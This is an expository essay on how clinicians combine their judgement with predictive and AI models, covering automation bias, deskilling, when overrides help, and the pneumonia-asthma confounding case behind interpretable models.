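The median change was 4 percentage points, but even that could affect who got a bed. Laxar and colleagues estimated that doctors had a 50% chance of admitting a patient whose survival they rated at 50.6%, and a 95% chance at 70.8%. On that curve, raising a rating from 50.6% to 54.6% would increase the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%. The experiment did not measure whether the second estimates were more accurate than the first, so it cannot show that the doctors changed their estimates too little.

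In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with the rational benchmark. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI prediction did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, hospitals would usually do better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

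### Doctors given a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 scored 92% alone but barely helped the doctors who could consult it. The doctors may have underweighted its advice, but the trial is not clear evidence of that. The scores covered the whole line of reasoning: three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final choice and the next steps. Doctors with the model scored 2 points higher than those without it, a difference statistically compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.

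But some of the doctors may never have seen the advice that scored 92%. The researchers got that score by giving GPT-4 each full case with a carefully developed prompt, while the doctors wrote their own questions, and more than half had used such a model less than once a month or never. The trial also has no record of what each doctor thought before consulting GPT-4, so nobody can calculate how much weight the doctors gave its advice.

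A follow-up suggests that how doctors worked with the model was a large part of the problem. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors the same cases as the earlier trial and scored them the same way. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, then compare its conclusions with the doctor's and criticise both. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The model alone scored 87%, close to its earlier level, so the doctors' improvement did not come from a better model.

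The doctors who answered first had two attempts at each case, so part of their 7-point gain may come from thinking again. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In a sample of 29 cases from the trial in which the doctor answered first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, the figure was 3%. The model had been instructed to analyze the case independently, but the doctor's answers apparently influenced its list. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would be counting the same opinion twice.

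### Explained advice

Developers often add explanations in the hope that clinicians will follow good advice and reject bad advice. In the Vienna experiment, about half of the advice, chosen at random, came with a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most. Doctors gave the advice a median weight of 31% with the chart and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Months later, the doctors who remembered the two systems rated the one with explanations 7 out of 10 for trust and the other 4, although both had given identical estimates.

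This was a poor test of good explanations, because some of the factors in the chart were fictional and all their values were random. Some doctors rightly questioned them. But it does show that an explanation can make doctors remember a system as more trustworthy without changing how much they use it.

A newer experiment used explanations that a model had actually written. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong. It gives ranges because the rate varied with whether the explanation was also wrong.

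| Format of advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain is too large to attribute to chance. The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors.

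Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice. The model was right in one more case out of 20 when it used this format, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7-point gap between it and the bare diagnosis. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but another analysis that adjusted statistically for errors in the advice still favoured it.

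The list of five diagnoses produced the worst results, although doctors are trained to think in such lists. It contained the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, including three of the seven in which the first item was wrong. Radiologists still mostly chose the first item. The model made different mistakes in different formats, so some of its errors in the list format may have been harder to spot.

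*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also concludes that explanations do not consistently protect clinicians from bad advice and sometimes increase their trust in it.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is following a model's advice when one's own evidence shows it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

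| Radiologists' experience | Correct when suggestion right | Correct when suggestion wrong | Correct overall (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions across the 40 mammograms. A person who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than that because they departed from about a fifth of the right suggestions and failed to correct most of the wrong ones. Experienced radiologists did better almost entirely because they corrected more of the wrong suggestions.

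These figures probably overstate the danger in practice. The system had just earned the radiologists' trust with 10 perfect answers, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment also had no readings done without AI for comparison. A larger study of 223 health professionals, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, included that comparison and reports that wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without advice.

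Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's advice. About 70% of doctors consulted it, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower.

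However, clinicians who agree with a wrong model have not always been influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. One of the researchers works for the assistant's maker.

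When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of the shared errors would probably have happened anyway, because the same cases misled both the doctors and the assistant. The remaining 17 points are a plausible estimate of automation bias, but the study was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Across all consultations, one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct 74.6% of the time with the assistant, up from 62.3% without it. If that gain held up with real patients, a hospital might reasonably accept some automation bias in return.

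### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians can catch a model's errors only if they are good at the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

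This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. The fall does resemble the pattern at the British hospitals where burst appendices became more common whenever the abdominal pain computer was unavailable. In Michigan, by contrast, doctors seem to have learnt from using the heart score and retained what they learnt. One possible reason is that the heart score used seven facts that a doctor could memorise, while a system that marks a suspicious patch on a screen detects the patch for the doctor.

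Lost skill is hard to notice while the model is working. If the doctor's typical error grows from 20 points to 30 while the model's stays at 10, their combined error with the best weights rises only from 8.9 points to 9.5. When the software is down and the doctor works alone, the typical error is 30 points instead of 20.

### Following the right advice

Hospitals that worry about clinicians rejecting a model often try to raise clinicians' trust in it, and judge success by how often they accept its advice. That measure can be badly misleading. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on a yes-or-no decision for 100 patients, and the model is right about 63 of them, as it might have been at Mount Sinai. A doctor who always accepted the advice would score perfectly on this measure but make the wrong decision for the other 37.

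| How the doctor responds | Good advice followed (of 63) | Bad advice followed (of 37) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 63 | 37 | 63 |
| Follows 62 times, at random | 39 | 23 | 53 |
| Follows 62 times, selectively | 50 | 12 | 75 |

The doctors in the second and third rows accept the advice equally often, but the one in the third row makes 22 more correct decisions. If the doctor in the second row trusted the model more, they could make at most 63 correct decisions, while the doctor in the third row would do worse with more trust. To do better than the model, a doctor has to tell its good advice from its bad.

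In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues about the reliability of AI advice help doctors judge it. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of its advice. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, although the true effect could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points.

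Half the cases contained errors, so there were far more for the warnings to catch than there would be with a good model in daily use. The warnings also depend on the other models making different mistakes from ChatGPT. If all of them misread a case in the same way, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

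## When a clinician should override the model, and how often overrides help

Paul Meehl, who found that formulas usually matched or beat experts, also described a case in which the expert should ignore the formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor then mentions that his patient has just broken his leg.

Broken legs are so rare that whoever built the equation had no reason to include them and probably had too few examples to work out a weight. Yet when someone has a broken leg, the injury is certain, and so is the fact that it will keep them from going out that evening. A doctor's reasons for overriding a risk score are seldom that certain. "She doesn't look right" may be a valuable observation, but two doctors might disagree about it, and neither could say how often patients who look that way turn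 out to be seriously ill.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis alert at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, that prompted staff to give intravenous fluids to a patient on dialysis. Fluids are a standard early treatment for sepsis, but a patient whose kidneys have failed can't get rid of the excess, which can flood the lungs. A clinician intervened in time. The patient may well have had sepsis, but the dialysis changed how staff should treat it, so clinicians would have needed to override even a perfectly accurate sepsis score.

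The Pittsburgh doctors who complained about old bundle branch blocks also had a reason to override the heart score, because it could not take into account how old an ECG change was.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), a review of the research, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Almost every patient is unusual in some way, so a doctor who wants a reason to disagree with the formula can usually find one.

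Unnecessary overrides can quickly outweigh the useful ones. Suppose a model is right about 85 of 100 patients and lacks a decisive fact about three of the 15 it gets wrong. A clinician who overrides it only for those three gets 88 right. Another clinician overrides it for the same three and for 12 others who merely seem exceptional. The model was probably right about ten or eleven of those 12, so this clinician gets about 79 right, fewer than the 85 the model gets right on its own.

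### How far one sign should move the risk

Most information that a clinician has and the model lacks is not decisive, so it should shift the model's estimate without replacing it. The size of the shift depends on the sign's likelihood ratio, which is how common the sign is among urgent patients divided by how common it is among other patients. For example, if half of urgent patients look grey and clammy and only 10% of the others do (invented figures), the ratio is 5.

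Say the model puts a patient's risk at 10%, and the clinician notices that look. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5 gives 5 to 9, and converting back gives

risk = 5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36%

Raising the estimate from 10% to 36% is correct only if the model's inputs include nothing about how the patient looks. If a nurse had already entered "grey and clammy" and the model had used it, the 10% would already reflect that sign. The patient's risk would still be 10%, and a clinician who raised the estimate would be counting the sign twice.

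What a clinician sees often overlaps partly with what the model already has. For example, patients who look grey tend to have a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and the model has both measurements. The clinician then needs to know how much more common the grey look is in urgent patients than in others *with the same vital signs*. It might be only twice as common.

| What the model already has | Likelihood ratio that remains | Correct risk |
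|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the sign | 5 | 36% |
| Vital signs that often go with it | 2 | 18% |
| The sign itself | 1 | 10% |

If the hospital escalates patients above 20%, only the case in the top row justifies an override. A clinician therefore has to know what information the model used as well as what they can see themselves, and few triage screens show the model's inputs clearly. A chart of the factors behind a score helps a little, but it usually lists only the few largest.

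The same arithmetic shows how strong a sign must be to justify an override. Dividing the odds at the threshold by the odds the model gives yields the likelihood ratio needed. The patient in the earlier invented example had an 18% risk at a hospital with a 10% threshold. To justify not escalating him, a nurse would need a reassuring fact with a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 or less, meaning it is at most about half as common in urgent patients as in others. If the model had put his risk at 50%, the ratio would have to be about 0.11 or less.

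A clinician should also lower the risk estimate when a worrying sign is absent. In the example, the estimate for a patient without the grey look should drop from 10% to about 6%. A clinician who only raises estimates will over-triage, even if each adjustment looks reasonable.

Even a well-judged override usually turns out to have been unnecessary. If the threshold for escalation is 20%, a clinician is right to escalate every patient with a 36% risk of being urgent, even though nearly two out of three of them will not be. Judging each override by whether the patient turned out to be ill would therefore count most of these good decisions as mistakes.

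### Do doctors know something the score does not?

A statistical test can show whether clinicians have private information without anyone having to say what it is. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applies one to doctors' decisions to admit or send home emergency patients with acute bleeding in the gut. The standard tool for assessing these patients is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, and international guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

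The test pairs patients who have identical inputs to the score. Suppose that in each of 20 pairs, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to have a dangerous bleed. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the score's inputs, the admitted patient would be the one with the bleed in about ten pairs. Chance alone would produce 16 or more such pairs less than 1% of the time. The actual test repeatedly swaps the doctor's decisions within pairs at random and checks how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

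The doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. Both can be true because a doctor can notice something real about one patient that the score misses, then misjudge the ordinary facts about the next five. A hospital that replaced these doctors with the score might make fewer errors in total but lose the useful information they add.

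The test is less reliable when the doctor's decision affects the outcome. A patient in hospital is more likely to receive a procedure than one at home, which can make the admission look justified. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a later analysis of the same kind of decision, notes that a gastrointestinal specialist typically decides whether an admitted patient needs urgent treatment to stop the bleeding. So the emergency doctor doesn't usually make the treatment decision used to judge the admission, though the specialist may never see a patient who was sent home.

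The Glasgow-Blatchford score adds up points from nine patient characteristics, so a doctor who beats it within a pair might just be combining the same nine facts better, which a better algorithm might also do. The 2024 method therefore searches for groups of patients whom no practical algorithm could tell apart using those facts. If doctors can still tell which of these patients are in danger, they must be using other information, and a better formula with the same inputs would not replace it.

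### Whom doctors test for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), economist Sendhil Mullainathan and emergency doctor Ziad Obermeyer examined whether doctors depart from predicted risk because they know something more or because they make mistakes. They studied which emergency patients doctors test for blocked heart arteries. The tests were stress tests, which check the heart under exertion, and catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart and injects dye. Patients benefit mainly when a test leads to a stent or bypass operation, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as worthwhile if it led to one of these.

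Researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from some of the patients at a large American hospital, using only what was on record when each patient arrived. The model then predicted whether a test would lead to treatment for other patients, and the researchers compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. The doctors never saw the predictions, so their choices were not overrides. But the comparison shows what would have happened if they had seen the model's advice and kept to their own decisions.

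Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as very low risk, and the tests rarely led to treatment. If the doctors had been acting on good reasons that were missing from the record, such as the way a patient described the pain, the tests should have led to treatment more often than the model predicted. Whatever the doctors had noticed was therefore mostly not a good reason to override the model.

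Doctors also left many of the highest-risk patients untested. This evidence is harder to interpret because nobody knows what a test would have found. The model was also trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test, and untested patients might differ in ways that doctors could see but that were missing from the model's data. For example, a doctor might reasonably skip the test for someone too frail to have an operation.

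Mullainathan and Obermeyer dealt with this by first excluding patients who were very old or already had a poor prognosis. They then counted deaths, later diagnoses of heart attack and other serious heart trouble among the untested patients over the following weeks. Untested patients whom the model rated high-risk had these events often enough that, by the usual clinical standards, doctors should have tested them. This measure misses heart attacks that nobody diagnosed, and it includes some deaths that a heart test could not have prevented.

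Their best evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some teams test more readily than others, and patients don't choose which team is on duty when they arrive. High-risk patients who arrived during a high-testing shift were less likely to die over the next year than similar patients who arrived during a low-testing one. Across all patients, more testing made no clear difference. This suggests that the low-testing teams were failing to test some high-risk patients who would have benefited.

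Teams that test more may also be more careful in other ways, which would explain lower mortality even if the tests did not help. It is less clear why the benefit would then be concentrated in the patients the model had picked out.

Money and fear of lawsuits should push testing in one direction, so they don't easily explain why the same hospital would test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms, especially chest pain. A model already has chest pain among its inputs, so a doctor who overrode a low score because "he has chest pain" would be making the double-counting error from the table.

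### The nurses who agreed with TriageGO

Triage nurses have at least been able to use a model's advice. TriageGO, the tool Levin describes, shows the nurse a recommended urgency level, and the nurse records whether they agree and assigns their own level. R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues published the main evaluation in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each introduced the tool.

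Nurses recognised 78.8% of critically ill patients before the change and 83.1% after it. Critically ill patients were those who later went to intensive care or died in hospital. The gain is more impressive because nurses seem to have rated a smaller share of patients as urgent. Levin's figures for the same visits imply that the share at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and it doesn't show that the tool helped patients live longer or recover better.

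Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool's recommendation. Nurses with high agreement rates generally did better than the tool alone, and those with low agreement rates did worse than it on every measure, according to the news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025). A hospital manager might conclude that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

The study doesn't support that conclusion, as Taylor and colleagues recognise. They suggest that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision support tool). Good nurses will agree with a good tool more often even if they never look at it, because both are usually right.

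Suppose the tool is right for 85% of patients when it judges whether a case is urgent, and two nurses make the same judgement without seeing its answer. One nurse is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's.

| | Right | Agrees with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger nurse | 90% | 78% |
| Weaker nurse | 70% | 64% |

The stronger nurse agrees with the tool more often and outperforms it, while the weaker nurse agrees less often and does worse than it. Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern, but here the tool influenced neither nurse. The mix of patients could also produce this pattern. A nurse who mostly sees sprained ankles will have little reason to disagree with the tool, whereas one who sees patients arriving by ambulance will have harder cases and disagree with it more often.

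The tool may also have helped the nurses who often agreed with it. To find out, researchers could compare each nurse's accuracy before and after they started using the tool, and see whether those who agreed with it most also improved the most. Better still, they could hide the recommendation for randomly chosen patients and compare each nurse's decisions with and without it.

A nurse who always agreed with the tool would perform exactly as well as it did. So if the high-agreement nurses did better than the tool on the same patients, their overrides must have helped on balance, whatever caused the difference between the groups. The low-agreement nurses' overrides did harm. A rule against overriding would have improved the low-agreement nurses' decisions but made the high-agreement nurses' decisions worse. This difference may also explain why combining nurse and model at Mount Sinai, where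 every nurse's answer carried the same weight, did not improve performance.

### Following disagreements to the outcome

A few recent studies have looked at what happened to patients after a doctor and a model disagreed. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compares a machine-learning model's predictions with doctors' decisions in 2020 about who could leave intensive care. Each unit in the table is one patient on one day. The doctors probably didn't see the predictions, so the cases where they differed from the model are best treated as disagreements rather than overrides.

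| | Model predicted discharge | Model predicted no discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor discharged the patient | 89 | 120 |
| Doctor kept the patient | 187 | 1,590 |

The doctor and the model agreed on 84.5% of these days, but that figure is high largely because the patient was plainly too ill to leave on most of them. On the 396 days when at least one of them favoured discharge, they agreed only 89 times, or 22%.

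Patients who left against the model's prediction were 2.2 times as likely to have an adverse outcome within 72 hours as patients the model predicted were ready. The uncertainty range runs from 1.1 to 4.9, so the true difference could be small or very large. Within the first 48 hours the ratio was 2.0, with a range that includes no difference.

These 120 patients apparently did worse than the others, though they should have done about as well if the doctors had known they were safer than they looked on paper. This doesn't establish that discharging them was a mistake. They may have been sicker to begin with and might have had the same trouble in an intensive care bed, or the doctor may have needed that bed for someone in greater danger. The data also can't show what would have happened to the patients on the other 187 days if they had left when the model predicted they could. They may have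 stayed a day too long, or the extra day may be why they did well.

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors at their health system responded in practice to alerts from a model. The model identified hospital patients at high risk of dying within 30 days so that doctors would talk to them about what care they wanted. Doctors could mark whether they agreed with each alert. They answered 1,830 alerts over four years and disagreed with 15.7% of them.

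The researchers tested whether using the doctors' answers improved the predictions more than ignoring them and raising the alert threshold from a score of 25% to 50%. Both methods were barely better than chance at separating the flagged patients who died from those who survived, with AUCs of roughly 0.55 to 0.57. Relying on the doctors caught more of the patients who died but raised more false alarms.

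With an AUC of 0.56, doctors may still have had some information the model lacked. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 flagged patients died. Doctors who disagreed with 15.7% of alerts and achieved that AUC would have disagreed about two of the 30 patients who died and 13 or 14 of the 70 who survived. So about 86% of the patients whose alerts they disputed would have survived, compared with 70% of all flagged patients. What the doctors knew would not have helped much with the other 84 alerts. The test was also hard because the flagged group already excluded the patients who were obviously going to live.

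Doctors disagreed with the model more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill. A mortality model almost certainly uses age and measures of illness already, so lowering its risk estimate for those reasons probably counts them twice. Doctors also disagreed more about patients with certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. The programme began in December 2020, when the disease was only a year old and a model could have had little data on it, so doctors treating it every day may have judged the risk better.

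Doctors were much more likely to record a conversation about the patient's wishes, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation instructions when they agreed with an alert than when they disagreed, though some may have been planning to do so anyway. Survival is a questionable test of whether an alert was wrong, because a patient with a 40% risk of death will probably live and may still have wanted the conversation.

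### Records that would tell good overrides from bad ones

Most hospitals that monitor overrides do so by counting them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A rate of 96% could mean that nearly all the alerts were useless or that doctors had stopped reading them.

To tell which overrides helped, a hospital would need to keep several things for every patient, including those for whom the clinician followed the advice:

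| Record | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| The model's risk estimate, its version, its inputs and the threshold | Shows which facts the model already had |
| Whether and when the clinician opened the advice | Separates overriding from never looking |
| The clinician's own judgement before seeing the advice | Shows whether the advice changed anything |
| The specific reason for an override, entered at the time | Allows someone to check it against the inputs |
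| What staff then did, and how soon | Shows whether treatment could have changed the outcome |
| Later events, including returns to other hospitals and deaths at home | Reveals harm to patients who were sent away |

Hospitals are least likely to have the third record, because it requires asking a busy nurse for an answer twice. They could collect it for only a random sample of patients.

With these records, the hospital can compare patients to whom the model gave the same risk, such as 10%. If 36% of the patients whom clinicians moved up turned out to be urgent, and only 6% of those they left alone, the clinicians were seeing something that the model missed. If the figure was 10% in both groups, their overrides were no better than random. A difference as large as 36% versus 10% would show up after a few dozen overrides. If the overridden patients' true rate was 15%, the hospital would need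 about 300 overrides at that risk level to detect the difference reliably, which is more than most individual nurses will ever make.

The choice of outcome can still distort the comparison. If the hospital counts admission to intensive care as proof of urgency, a doctor who overrides the model and sends a patient there will be counted as right, whether or not the patient needed it. Prompt treatment can make a correct upward override look unnecessary, as it would for the man with the allergic reaction. Heerschap and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives with stroke symptoms and goes home after a scan rules out a stroke. Rating that patient as urgent was still correct. They also note that a patient who needs intensive care in one hospital might stay on an ordinary ward in another hospital whose wards have better monitoring.

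For these reasons, outcomes are a better guide to whether overrides help when combined with a review by experienced clinicians. The reviewers read what was known when the patient arrived, without being told the outcome or which triage level came from the model. The sample should include cases in which the clinician followed the model's advice, because otherwise the review will miss overrides that should have happened.

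*Learning from Disagreement* goes further and proposes using clinicians' overrides to train the model. It deals with long-term illness, where the same doctor gets recommendations about the same patients for months and can see how the patients fare. Training on overrides would be riskier in an emergency department, where doctors seldom learn what happened to their patients afterwards. A model that learnt from every override would pick up the doctors' excessive attention to chest pain along with their real discoveries.

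Recording clinicians' reasons for overriding an alert is a safer way to improve it. A colleague can check a specific reason like "on dialysis" in a minute, but can't check "intuition", the reason doctors gave most often in the Dutch HEART trial. If nurses keep entering "on dialysis", the hospital can add dialysis to the alert's inputs so that nurses no longer have to catch the problem alone.

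## Accurate models that could harm patients

Some models, unlike the sepsis alert that did not account for dialysis, have faults that no extra input would fix. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh found such a fault in models they were building to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. The models already included asthma as an input, and they learnt from accurate hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

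### The pneumonia project

Hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, according to Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. Patients with mild cases would usually be more comfortable at home too, so the researchers wanted to find as many of these patients as they safely could.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 adults and tested them on another 4,352. All 14,199 were inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and about 11% died in hospital. The models could use 46 facts about each patient, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The database kept the most abnormal reading from the first 48 hours in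 hospital, so a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient would not always have had these readings.

One of the eight models was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple units connected by adjustable weights. This one had about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues noted that it is difficult to see what such a network has learnt or to correct it with medical knowledge. The network was not clearly better than the other models on the study's main measure. For every model, fewer than 1.5% died among the 30% of patients with the highest predicted chance of survival.

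The network's lead is clearer in the AUC. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these inpatients, and by 0.86 to 0.77 on another dataset. That dataset was apparently the one in the 2005 study, which covered 2,287 patients, some in hospital and some at home. The models in that study predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. Neither result compares the network with doctors.

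A simpler program in the same project produced rules that anyone could read. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give the example of a rule that classes patients under 23 as low-risk if their blood oxygen is above a certain level. To make the program cautious, they penalized it more for calling a patient low-risk who then died than for the opposite mistake. With a penalty 30 times as high, the rules classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those (1%) died.

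On one of the datasets, the program also produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, but doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls the project's doctors saying that this was "probably" the reason, and that asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get care faster. Neither account reports testing this explanation.

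The network was the most accurate model, but the researchers ruled it out of their planned clinical trial. They could have dealt with the asthma error, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried that it had learnt similar patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially intensive care, the network might rate them as low-risk too. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it, so they chose that model instead.

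So the people who rejected the network were its own developers, some of whom were doctors. No emergency doctor ever had the chance to override it.

### Risk under past care and risk at home

Take all the patients who share a set of facts, such as 60-year-olds with asthma and a fast pulse. A model trained on past records estimates their risk under the care that doctors used to give them:

risk under past care = (share sent to intensive care × death rate there) + (share sent to a ward × death rate there) + (share sent home × death rate at home)

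A doctor who is thinking of sending such a patient home needs a different figure:

risk if sent home = death rate if all such patients went home

Confounding by treatment makes a group's recorded death rate in hospital much lower than its death rate would be at home when doctors have given that group especially intensive care. All 14,199 patients in the records were treated in hospital, so the records contained no information about the risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that any model built from these data assumes that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would do no worse as outpatients, though asthmatics were probably an exception.

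This example uses invented figures to illustrate the harm. Suppose a hospital used to admit all 1,000 pneumonia patients in the table. A model predicts each group's past death rate exactly, and the hospital starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 5%.

| Group | Patients | Past care | Predicted risk | Risk at home | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
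| Asthma | 100 | Intensive care | 2% | 20% | 2 | 20 |
| Mild, no asthma | 500 | Ward | 3% | 3% | 15 | 15 |
| Severe, no asthma | 400 | Ward | 20% | 35% | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 97 | 115 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on past patients, yet following it causes 18 more deaths. If the hospital had sent home only the mild group, it would have freed 500 beds without any extra deaths. The example assumes that doctors always follow the advice. Many would refuse to send home an asthmatic who was struggling to breathe, but a doctor who sees only "2%" on a screen can't tell that the figure is so low because of asthma.

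Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not reveal the fault, because the asthmatics in those records also went to intensive care. The dangerous model would even score better, with an AUC of 0.738 on past patients, compared with 0.732 for a model that correctly ranked the same patients by their risk at home. The second model would also look badly calibrated, because it would predict 20 deaths among the asthmatics when only two had died.

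Records of patients treated at home can help reveal this kind of fault, but only partly. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) describes a rule with five risk classes that researchers derived from the same 14,199 inpatients. They checked it on 38,039 more inpatients, whose records could not have revealed the fault, and then on the 2,287 patients in the other dataset, which included people treated at home. But doctors chose who stayed at home, and an asthmatic they sent home was probably in unusually good condition, so that patient's recovery is weak evidence of how the admitted asthmatics would have done at home.

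The asthma pattern is still useful for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many pneumonia patients will survive needs to know their risk under usual care, and would predict less accurately without the pattern.

### Models that doctors can read and edit

About twenty years after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatients with a type of model meant to be both accurate and readable. Like a logistic risk score, it adds up a number for each fact and converts the total into a probability. But each fact has a curve instead of a fixed weight, and the curve can take whatever shape fits the data. The model also has terms for a few pairs of facts:

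total = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(breathing rate) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

The pneumonia model had 46 terms for single facts and 10 for pairs of facts, and a doctor can look at a graph of each. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until age 50, then climbs to +0.35 at age 86. That difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.62, or about 1.9.

The readable model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two machine-learning methods that are much harder to read. Caruana considers the readable model as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, so doctors would not have had to give up accuracy on these patients to see how the model worked.

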